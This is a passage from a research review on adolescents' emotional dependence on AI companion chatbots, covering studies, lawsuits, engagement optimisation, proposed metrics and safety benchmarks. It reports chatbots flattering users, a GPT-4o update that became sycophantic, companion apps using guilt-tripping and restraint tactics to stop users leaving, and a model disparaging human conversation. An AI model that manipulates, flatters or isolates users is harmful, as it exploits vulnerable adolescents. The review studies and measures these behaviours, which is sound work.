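| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | below 0.001 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.025 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.015 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | below 0.001 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.082 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, which would mean that a chatbot can be open about being a machine without seeming less helpful. The ratings don't support this well, and the non-human style probably did seem somewhat less helpful. The gap in helpfulness (0.41) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31), and given the spread of the ratings, a simple comparison of the two helpfulness averages would be clearly significant. Their p-value of 0.082 comes from a model that also includes background characteristics.

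Among adolescents who liked at least one of the chatbots, 66.8% preferred the relational style, 13.8% preferred the non-human style and 19.4% liked both equally. A further 27 adolescents, about one in ten, did not want to chat with either. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, but 53.4% preferred the relational style and 28.8% the non-human one.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the non-human style. They averaged 46.6 against 51.9 on a scale where 50 is typical and the standard deviation is 10. They also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their friendships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both styles equally. Depressive symptoms did not clearly differ.

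Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that relational chatbots appeal most to vulnerable adolescents. However, an anxiety score of 51.3 is about average, so most of that gap arises because the adolescents who preferred the non-human style were unusually calm, and there were only about 35 of them. Kim and colleagues also measured everything only once, so they can't tell whether poor relationships make a relational chatbot attractive or something else explains both.

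The main limitation is still that the adolescents only read the conversations instead of taking part in them. The transcripts also differed in more than the reminder that AI has no feelings. In the relational version, the chatbot praised the student as "super brave", and the student sounded more upset from the start ("Today was awful" instead of "Today wasn't good"). The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the reminder.

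The sample was also unusual, since 58% of the adolescents had used a companion app such as Character.AI or Replika. Still, the result is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' experiment, in which adults became more attached to warm versions of an AI than to cold ones. Warm wording probably makes both adolescents and adults feel closer to a chatbot, but the two studies' measures are too different to tell whether the effect is stronger in adolescents.

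### Age and the appeal of chatbots

Kim and colleagues found no link between adolescents' age and how human-like the chatbots seemed to them. Younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.15 between age and trust). The adolescents' ages spanned only four years, which makes age differences hard to detect. The parents' ratings of both chatbots could provide a direct comparison between adolescents and adults, but Kim and colleagues did not analyse them.

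Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs (2025), in *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, found a clearer age difference in the use of My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot. They surveyed 303 pupils with an average age of 15.9 at five Belgian secondary schools in August and September 2023. About 70% had sent My AI at least one message. The odds of having used it fell by 28% with each year of age, and the coefficients imply that roughly 85% of 13-year-olds and 60% of 17-year-olds had tried it.

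Younger users also reported more positive feelings after chatting with it. Scores for feelings such as happiness and inspiration were 0.13 points lower for each additional year of age, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Age was not linked to negative feelings such as distress. Positive feelings averaged 2.04 and negative ones 1.58, so most users seem to have felt little of either.

Vanhoffelen and colleagues point out that younger adolescents tend to have more positive feelings in general, which could explain part of the difference. Snapchat had also made My AI free to all users only that April, so the survey may have measured curiosity about a new feature. The survey did not cover what pupils talked about with My AI, and it counted pupils as users even if they had used it only once for something trivial, such as a joke.

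In surveys about emotional support, the age pattern reverses. In Common Sense Media's 2026 census, the share of AI users who had discussed their feelings with AI rose with age. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) reports that seeking mental health advice from chatbots was most common at 18 to 21. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), the odds were 3.65 times as high in an older age group as among 12- to 14-year-olds (interval 1.98 to 6.74). Younger adolescents may enjoy chatbots more, but older ones may have more problems they want to discuss privately.

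The appeal seems to decline again later in adulthood. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 American chatbot users, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. The younger group used chatbots more often (3.75 versus 3.44 out of 5) and found them more comforting (3.50 versus 3.11 out of 7). The paper lists effect sizes of 0.98 and 1.7, but these appear to be the standard deviations, which would make the actual effect sizes about 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations.

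Lonelier people in the younger group were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans. This link was not significant in the older group, but its strength did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.081). Even a clear difference between people of 20 and 50 would not show what happens at 14, and people who find chatbots more appealing are not necessarily harmed more by them.

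### Obstacles to experiments with minors

Experiments with minors usually need a parent's consent, which slows recruitment. Matheson and colleagues planned to recruit for two weeks but needed 12, partly because parents had to read and understand the study information. The researchers added a video to help. The trial also took place at the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic in Brazil, which probably contributed to the delay.

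Requiring parental consent also affects who takes part. A boy who hides his AI girlfriend from his parents is unlikely to ask them to sign a consent form for a study of AI companions. Vanhoffelen and colleagues used passive consent, in which pupils can take part unless a parent objects. That may be acceptable for a short survey, but it is much harder to justify for an experiment that changes how a child gets emotional support.

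Giving an AI companion to a child who doesn't use one raises a more basic ethical problem. Common Sense Media (2025) recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions, because popular ones readily produced sexual material and dangerous advice in its tests. An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse a trial that assigned such a product to 13-year-olds. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Conversational AI and young people's mental health*, argue that adolescents already rely on chatbots, so researchers should now ask how to design them rather than whether adolescents should use them. Their argument supports experiments that test ways to make existing use safer, but not ones that recruit new users.

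Researchers who try to exclude minors may still include some who gave false ages. About 37% of Belgian children aged 6 to 11 use Snapchat at least occasionally, although its minimum age is 13. Teenagers told Ha's team that age verification doesn't work, according to EducationHQ. If a company tested a warmer chatbot on accounts registered to adults, some of its subjects would be children whose parents had never agreed, and their results would count as adult data.

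Participants may also not use what they are assigned. In the Brazilian trial, 62% of the adolescents assigned to Topity never opened it. If the same share never opened the companion in a companion trial, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations among users would shrink to about 0.04 across everyone assigned to it. Researchers would need about seven times as many participants to detect the smaller effect.

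Short trials are also poorly suited to measuring development. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) tested an AI programme for psychological support in a 12-week trial with 977 university students aged 18 to 32, and followed them for another three months. Six months is long for this field, but adolescents learn to handle friendships over years. During a longer trial, however, companies may change the chatbot so much that the results no longer apply to the current product.

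### Designs that avoid some of these obstacles

Researchers could ask adolescents to pause their use of AI companions. Nobody would receive a new and possibly harmful product, and the experiment would test displacement directly by measuring whether time with friends rises. An adolescent who depends on the chatbot to calm down might become very distressed during the pause, so researchers would need to offer other support and let participants resume at any time. The most dependent users might also decline to take part, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

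Researchers could also randomise one design feature among existing users, as the mathematics experiment did. Half might get a companion that regularly says it has no feelings, while the rest keep the usual version. This would show which version leads to less dependence but, like Kirk and colleagues' experiment, would not show whether either is better than no companion.

For a product that seems beneficial, researchers can randomise when participants get access. Matheson and colleagues invited their control group to use Topity at the end of the study, so nobody was permanently denied access. But the comparison ends once both groups have access, which makes slow effects on development hard to detect.

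Friends can affect one another, so it sometimes makes sense to randomise whole schools. *Three cluster randomised controlled trials in Portugal, Czechia and the United Kingdom* (Malhotra, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to do this for a programme of social play meant to strengthen pupils' real-world connections. A similar trial of restrictions on AI companions could measure effects on users' friends as well as on users. But it would need a large sample, because pupils at the same school tend to be alike. If 30 schools had 100 pupils each and differences between schools accounted for 2% of the variation in loneliness, the 3,000 pupils would provide about as much information as 1,000 individually randomised ones (3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.02)).

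Sudden age restrictions offer a way to study the loss of a companion without running an experiment. K-12 Dive reported that Character.AI would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Because 17-year-olds were due to lose these chats while 18-year-olds kept them, researchers could compare how the two groups changed over the same months. If time with friends rose by 0.8 hours a week among the 17-year-olds and by 0.5 among the 18-year-olds, the estimated effect of the restriction would be 0.3 hours a week. If 40% of the 17-year-olds had registered as adults and kept their access, the estimated effect on those who lost access would be 0.5 hours a week (0.3 ÷ 0.6).

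This comparison assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Many people leave school at 18, which alters how often they see their friends, so researchers should check whether the same age groups diverged in the previous year. News of lawsuits against the company might also have led parents to tighten their rules for younger users at the same time. Some users may have moved to another chatbot, so the result would show the effect of losing one product rather than of giving up AI companionship. A finding about 17-year-olds also might not hold for 12-year-olds.

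Researchers could extend the method to younger ages by comparing adolescents of the same age in states that restrict companions and states that don't. Nagata and colleagues note that American states have passed differing rules on AI. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, recommends reviewing the impact of such laws once they are in force. Such a review would be far more informative if researchers surveyed adolescents about their friendships and chatbot use before the law took effect.

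## How the pursuit of engagement can produce dependence

Kirk and colleagues decided how warm the chatbot in their experiment would be, whereas companies often choose the version of a product that people use most. Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to increase time spent, messages sent or return visits. It can make adolescents dependent on a chatbot even if everyone at the company only wants to make something people like.

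### How companion apps earn money

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, Character.AI made most of its revenue by charging $9.99 a month for premium features such as voice calls. Its annualized revenue in 2025 was about $30 million. At that price, it would have had at most 250,000 subscribers, or just over 1% of its 20 million monthly users, so the company depended on a small minority who cared enough about the chatbots to pay.

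Companies that sell advertising earn more from longer sessions because they can show more ads. Under a flat subscription, each extra message uses computing power without adding revenue, so the most profitable subscriber would chat rarely and never cancel. But people who rarely use a service are presumably more likely to cancel it, so companies that sell subscriptions also have a reason to bring users back every day.

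Product teams therefore track how many people use the app each day, how long they stay, and retention, the share who still use it after a period such as 30 days. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that daily and weekly return rates became the main measures of success for ChatGPT. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that retention is a particular problem for companion apps, which have very long sessions but lose many users over time.

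### How product tests select what brings people back

Companies often choose between versions of an app with an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users keep the current version and others get a new one. Suppose a company tests a change to its AI companion on 20,000 users aged 13 to 17. For half of them, the companion sends a message every evening about something the user mentioned earlier. After 30 days, 4,400 of the 10,000 who get these messages still use the app, compared with 4,000 of the 10,000 who don't. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large, so the company gives everyone the evening messages.

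Suppose that 1,000 of the users who got the messages started answering them instead of calling friends, and each lost three hours a week with friends. Otherwise, 400 of them would have left the app, and those 400 account for the entire gain in retention. Average time with friends across all 10,000 users fell from 10 hours a week to 9.7, but the company never asked about it.

Another change, better stories, might keep 400 extra users who would otherwise have watched videos.

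| Version | Still using the app after 30 days | Time with friends per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current version | 40% | 10.0 hours |
| Evening messages | 44% | 9.7 hours |
| Better stories | 44% | 10.0 hours |

A company that looks only at retention can't tell the harmful change from the harmless one. Nobody has to intend the harm, and whoever designed the evening messages may have thought they were kind. The loss is also hard to notice, because time with friends varies so much between teenagers that a survey of 500 users from each group would probably miss a drop of 0.3 hours a week. Yet if the company made six such changes in a year and their effects added up, users would spend an average of 1.8 fewer hours a week with friends.

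### How training on ratings does the same

Training can select for engagement too. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI explains, a developer scores a model's responses and updates the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can reflect accuracy, safety and whether users like the replies. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot that his friend ignored him at lunch. One reply agrees that the friend was cruel, and another asks whether the friend was having a bad day. If users give more thumbs-up to replies that take their side, training on those ratings will make such replies more common, even without a rule favouring flattery.

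Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that an update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users rated it well in A/B tests. The company restored an earlier version a few days later and acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

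The episode is good evidence that tests and ratings can select for behaviour a company doesn't want, but it doesn't show that the update made anyone dependent. OpenAI reversed the update quickly because the flattery was obvious.

### Features that can prolong use

Affirming replies make a chatbot pleasant to talk to. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, adults tried three chatbot styles, and more than half chose the sycophantic one. Claims of feeling give users a reason to return that is unrelated to their own needs. If a character says it was lonely all day, a 13-year-old may open the app out of duty. Adults in Kirk and colleagues' study became more attached to chatbot versions that simulated emotions, but those versions also joked and were warmer in other ways, so the claims of feeling may not have caused the stronger attachment.

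Memory is harder to judge because it is so useful. A girl who has told a chatbot about her parents' divorce doesn't have to explain it again every time she is upset. But she would have to explain it to a new app or a new friend, so she may stay with the chatbot even after she stops enjoying the conversations.

Unprompted messages let the company start conversations that the user hadn't planned. A message wishing a nervous boy luck before an exam might help him. But a company has the most to gain from messaging people who have stopped visiting, some of whom will be trying to quit.

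Rewards for returning, such as points or a count of consecutive days, can bring users back even when they have nothing to talk about. A boy who has visited 60 days in a row may open the app only to keep the count going. This habit is not emotional dependence, but daily visits give him more chances to start using the chatbot to manage his moods. No experiment seems to have tested separately how memory, unprompted messages and rewards affect adolescents' dependence.

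### What companions reply when users say goodbye

The best-studied feature is resistance to goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues first examined three collections of chatbot conversations and found that between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. The share passed 50% in long conversations. An app that tries to keep users when they say goodbye will therefore do so most often with its most engaged users.

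The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each one was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Shows ads | Sells premium extras | Manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
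| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes one of the six apps, Flourish. With Flourish included, the share is 31%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and 13% described physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm.

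Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But how an app earns money doesn't fully explain the differences between apps. Among the other five, Chai shows ads and had the fewest manipulative replies, while Replika has no ads and had more than twice as many. Six apps are too few to establish how much the business model matters.

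The audit also doesn't show why the replies were manipulative. Developers may have asked for such replies, or training may have favoured them because they kept people chatting. The language model could also be imitating possessive lovers from fiction. Users may have written the behaviour into some characters, since the researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and Character.AI's users create millions of its characters.

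To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults (average age 42) chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion either said goodbye politely or used one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

When the chatbot replied with a polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective tactic, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," kept them for 98 seconds and drew 3.60 messages. The other four kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper describes the effect as an increase of up to 14 times, and the averages for messages imply nearly 16 times. These multiples are large because almost nobody kept writing after a polite goodbye, and the most time any tactic added was 82 seconds.

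People seem to have stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. In 75% of the 250 conversations reviewed in which participants had kept writing, they said again that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, with 1,160 American adults, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so the tactic doesn't require a long relationship.

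An extra minute of chatting is not dependence. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many had no pressing reason to leave. A tired 14-year-old talking to a familiar character might find it much harder to go, but nobody has run this experiment with adolescents. Guilt did not explain why adults stayed after one short chat, but De Freitas and colleagues think it could matter more in longer or more intimate relationships. Some of the teenagers on Reddit described feeling guilty about neglecting a chatbot. The risk is probably greatest for users already trying to cut down, because they have to leave a conversation each time they try to stop.

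### Why a company might limit dependence

High engagement can also mean that a product is good. A shy girl may return to a chatbot every day because it helps her practise what to say to her classmates. A company that removed every feature that raised retention would remove many useful ones, including the better stories in the example above.

Manipulation can also drive users away. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 American adults (average age 46) to read an exchange from a fictional app and rate, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 when the companion said a neutral goodbye, 74 when it grabbed the user's arm, and 70 when it begged the user not to leave. Participants were also more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued over the last two replies than over the neutral goodbye.

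But the promise of "one more thing" scored only 43, no worse than a neutral goodbye, and participants were no more likely to think the company should be sued over it. Companies that fear losing customers might therefore drop the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one. The participants were rating an imagined app they had never used, and someone attached to a companion may tolerate more.

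Concern for reputation and legal liability also restrains companies, most effectively when the harm is visible, as with ChatGPT's flattery. A teenager who gradually stops ringing her cousin is unlikely to complain to the company, and it would be hard to prove in court that the app was responsible.

### What documents show about minors

No internal document that sets an engagement target for minors' use of AI companions seems to have become public. The closest evidence concerns minors' access to Meta's chatbots and the protections they were given, not how often Meta wanted them to return. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, a Reuters report, describes internal Meta documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company in January 2026. According to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to AI companions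 that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Storyboard18 adds that messages from March 2024 suggested he opposed parental controls for the chatbots, though he wrote none of the disclosed messages.

In a lawsuit against Character.AI and its founders, Kentucky's attorney general (2026) alleges more directly that the company designed characters to entice children and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing. The complaint quotes one founder, Noam Shazeer, as saying in 2023 that the company should launch "as fast as we can", which is evidence of haste but not of a plan to make children dependent.

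The company knew that it had many young users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises a court filing by a group of states, reports that people had created 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025 and had declared an age under 18 on 2.1 million of them, or about one in ten. The true number was probably higher, since some minors give a false age.

### The lawsuits

A family's 2024 wrongful death lawsuit brought the issue to public attention. According to Bot Mutiny, the family alleged that a 14-year-old boy had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot, and that the chatbot had sexually exploited him and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. That December, Michigan Public (2024) reported on a lawsuit by the parents of two minors in Texas. In September 2025, another parent suing the company told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that their son had needed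 psychiatric hospital care and was living in a treatment centre.

In early 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide among teenagers, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Because the cases did not go to trial, the settlements don't establish whether the company's chatbots caused the harm. Kentucky sued the company on 8 January 2026 and was still the only state to have done so by mid-October, according to Bot Mutiny.

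### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about companion chatbots. Among other things, the FTC asked how they made money from engagement and how they tested for harm to children. The inquiry was a fact-finding study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

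This FTC investigation is separate from a newer one into the risks of AI more broadly, which CBS News reported on 30 September 2026 in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

### Character.AI's restriction on minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. According to Fortune (2025), it first limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit before that date. The company attributed the decision at least partly to questions from regulators. Because the lawsuits, the Senate hearing and the FTC's inquiry all came within about a year of the announcement, it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed.

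Kentucky alleges in its complaint that children can get around the restriction by entering a false birthdate, and that under-18s can still use Stories, a feature in which they set up scenarios between characters. The states that made the court filing add that the restriction is voluntary, so the company or a buyer could remove it at any time.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is now likely to change owners. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as blaming its high costs, combined with possible legal liabilities and its dealings with regulators. But Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's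 *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that protecting minors ruins a companion business. It also shows that a company can have millions of engaged users and still lose money on them.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the bidding for the app with an offer of over $32 million. An investment fund backs the buyer. A Delaware court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

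In October, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to check ages with more than a self-reported birthdate. By December, 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale over the transfer of users' chat histories.

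In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI promises that no accounts of under-18s will go to the buyer. It describes the buyer as committed to high safety standards but does not say whether the restriction on open-ended chats will remain. The promise may also miss many minors. The states believe Character.AI misclassified a significant amount of under-18s' data as adult data between 2022 and 2025, so the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult could go to the buyer, along with all their conversations.

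## What developers should measure before and after release

Return visits can't show displacement, so developers also need to measure outcomes outside the app, such as hours spent with friends. Developers have no accepted set of metrics for these outcomes. Li and colleagues propose metrics that auditors could check, but present them as an agenda for evaluation rather than a validated standard.

### A proposed set of metrics

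The table below is also a proposal, and all its warning thresholds are new. "Established" means researchers have already used the instrument, though not necessarily with adolescents or to decide whether a product is safe. SD stands for standard deviation, and "later group" means adolescents who keep the current version for now.

| What to measure | Instrument | Timing | Comparison | Warning threshold | How it can mislead | Status |
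| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respecting a goodbye | 300 scripted farewells | Before each release | Current version | Any manipulative reply | Replies may change after months of chatting | Established |
| Claiming feelings | Simulated chats with teenagers | Before each release | Current version | More claims than now | Simulated teenagers may not write like real ones | Established |
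| Pointing to people | Simulated teenagers who accept or refuse help | Before each release | Current version | More failures than now | A stock line about trusted adults may pass | Established |
| Emotional dependence | Yang and colleagues' five items, plus questions on failed attempts to stop | Start, then 1, 3 and 6 months | Later group | Interval includes a rise of 0.10 SD | Enthusiasm can look like need | Items established, questions proposed |
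| Time with people | Phone prompts about free time | Start, then 1, 3 and 6 months | Later group | Interval includes a loss of 0.10 SD | Adolescents may ignore prompts when with friends | Established |
| Turning to people | Whom they told about their last real problem, and in what order | Start, then 3 and 6 months | Later group | 5 percentage points fewer told a person | Some will have had no problem to tell | Proposed |
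| Expectations of people | Ibrahim and colleagues' question on the effort of being understood, plus friends' ratings | Start, then 3 and 6 months | Later group | Interval includes a worsening of 0.10 SD | Expectations may change without behaviour changing | Question established in adults, ratings proposed |
| Sleep | Sleep diary and overnight phone use | One week at each survey | Later group | 10 minutes less a night | An idle phone doesn't prove that its owner is asleep | Established |
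| School | Attendance and grades | Each term | Later group | One extra day absent, or grades 0.10 SD lower | Homework help from the same chatbot can raise grades | Established |
| Benefits | Loneliness scale, answered before that day's chat | Start, then 1, 3 and 6 months | Later group | No improvement after 3 months | Lonely adolescents may gain even if the average doesn't move | Established |

Three of the thresholds use the confidence interval so that a company can't pass by running a trial too small to detect an effect. If dependence rose by 0.03 standard deviations more with the new feature than without it in a trial with 200 adolescents per group, the interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.23. The company would have to run a larger trial to show that a rise of 0.10 is unlikely.

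The dependence metric works only for changes to an existing companion. If the product is new, the comparison group has no companion to depend on, so it will score close to zero. The developer could instead ask everyone what they do to calm down when upset, and ask those with the companion to go without it for a week.

Benefits belong in the table because a chatbot that helps no one could still pass most of the other tests. Benefits other than reduced loneliness are also worth measuring. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted think of an adolescent's wellbeing as a capacity that includes tolerating frustration and learning from other people's honest reactions. By that standard, a companion has helped a shy girl if she finds it easier to talk to classmates on days when she hasn't used it.

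### Tests without users

Developers can test a model's behaviour before any adolescent uses it. The simplest method is to send it fixed prompts and classify the replies. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 such prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours, and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. In the four models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, reinforcing replies were much more common than boundary-maintaining ones.

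Newer models show a similar tendency. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) applied INTIMA's measures to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and to people who had given emotional support in text chats. All eight models scored higher than the human supporters on agreeing with the user and on trying to keep the conversation going. The simulated users were not specifically adolescents.

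Kwok and colleagues also found that testing one message at a time misses part of a model's behaviour. They gave four models equally personal messages after different conversations. In 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%), the replies differed significantly depending on what the user had disclosed earlier. When simulated users opened up and then returned to small talk, 30 of the 38 differences caused by opening up were still detectable four messages later, at a little over half their original size. A model that responds sensibly to "I like talking to you" in a new chat might therefore respond differently after the user has confided in it for an hour.

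More recent benchmarks use whole conversations. One model plays the user, the model under test replies, and a third model judges the transcript. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 such conversations with ten models, using matched teenage and adult characters. Twelve of their criteria describe behaviour that could encourage emotional dependence, such as claiming feelings or undermining the user's other relationships. On average, the models avoided the behaviour in 35% of the relevant conversations. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided it in about 60%.

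The models most often failed by inviting the user to continue or come back, which they avoided in only one in 60 conversations (1.7%). This criterion may be too strict, since a friendly "let me know how it goes" could count as a failure. Other failures are harder to excuse. When a simulated user complained about a sister's unhelpful advice and pressed for a comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". It had already acknowledged lacking human empathy, so a disclaimer alone doesn't prevent this kind of reply.

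The models also claimed thoughts or feelings about the user 10 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults. But each criterion had only three scenarios per age group, so with ten models the gap is three conversations out of 30. Across all 809 criteria, which also cover subjects such as health and law, the models did slightly better with teenagers.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test for adolescents. Twelve clinicians helped design it, and it covers 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with 13- to 17-year-olds. The researchers ran the conversations with and without a hidden instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should avoid encouraging emotional dependence. They counted a scenario as a failure if the chatbot failed in any version of it. With the instruction, the failure rate for emotional dependence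 fell from 54% to 15%.

That is a large improvement for a paragraph of text, but most replies only partly met the standard. The share that partly met it rose from 42% to 67%, while the share that fully met it rose only from about 4% to 18%. A company could therefore make its chatbot look much safer by reporting only the failure rate than by reporting the share of replies that fully met the standard.

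SAFE-Teen also tests what happens when a simulated teenager refuses help. The researchers copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot suggested outside support, then had the teenager accept in one copy and decline in the other. Declining raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points without the instruction and by 1.6 points with it. This matters because the adolescents most at risk of displacement may be the ones who refuse to talk to somebody else.

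The results depend heavily on how researchers simulate and judge the conversations:

- In ImpactBench, reviewers judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of the conversations they checked. The failure rates therefore don't show how often ordinary users meet such replies.
- *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts evaluate chatbots, warns that artificial "child" messages often resemble adults' prompts. Clinicians rated SAFE-Teen's simulated teenagers as realistic, but no adolescents checked them.
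- Automated judges make mistakes. In ImpactBench, outside experts agreed with the judge in 83% of the cases they reviewed.
- A single score for empathy can reward flattery, which is why *CompanionBench* (2026) separates a reply's warmth from its substance.

Developers can reduce these problems by having adolescents review the simulated messages and by testing the product with the same hidden instructions and memory it will have after release. They can also calculate how many farewells to test. If none of 300 scripted farewells produces a manipulative reply, the true rate for that kind of farewell is probably below 1%. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out dependence, because these tests measure only the chatbot's behavior, and adolescents can come to depend on a chatbot that never claims to have feelings and always lets them leave.

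### Trials with consenting adolescents

To learn what happens to users, developers need trials in which adolescents agree to take part and their parents consent. The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two equal groups, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d (in standard deviations), the number per group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

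The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection (power). For an effect of 0.10, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 adolescents per group. With groups of that size, if the feature is harmless, there is also an 80% chance that the interval will exclude a harm of 0.10.

Measuring everyone at the start reduces the number of participants the trial needs. If starting scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, they account for 49% (0.7²) of the variation in final scores. Adjusting for them leaves 51% of the variation, so the developer needs about 800 participants per group (0.51 × 1,570). If a quarter of participants drop out, it has to recruit nearly 1,070 per group, and the dropouts could still bias the result.

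Halving the size of the effect a study must detect quadruples the sample it needs. In the earlier example, the evening messages reduced the average user's time with friends by 0.3 hours a week. If the standard deviation of time with friends is six hours, that is an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. To detect it, the developer would need about 6,300 adolescents per group, or 3,200 with a good starting measure.

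Testing more outcomes makes a harmless feature more likely to fail at least one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of the three interval thresholds in the table, and the results are independent, it has a 51% chance of passing all three. Raising each chance to 90% would raise the overall chance to 73%, but without a baseline measurement this takes about 2,100 adolescents per group. Failing a threshold should therefore lead to further study, not an automatic ban. Developers should also publish their main outcomes and thresholds in advance, because otherwise they could emphasize whichever results look best.

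### What a pre-release trial cannot reveal

A trial in which 1,000 adolescents use a new companion can easily miss rare harms. Suppose none of them has a crisis when the service goes down. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trial is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 crises among a million users. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the developer would need to see no cases among about 30,000 participants.

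The average result may also not show harm to a small group. If one participant in ten is very lonely at the start, a trial with 800 adolescents per group has only 80 very lonely participants in each. Even with a good baseline measure, the trial has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect on them only if the effect is 0.32 standard deviations or larger.

A six-month trial is too short to show effects on social development, and it will mostly miss adolescents who hide their chatbot use from their parents. It also cannot reproduce a school where everyone has an AI companion.

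Because companies continually update their models, hidden instructions and memory features, Li and colleagues recommend repeated audits and public records of changes that affect safety.

### A staged release

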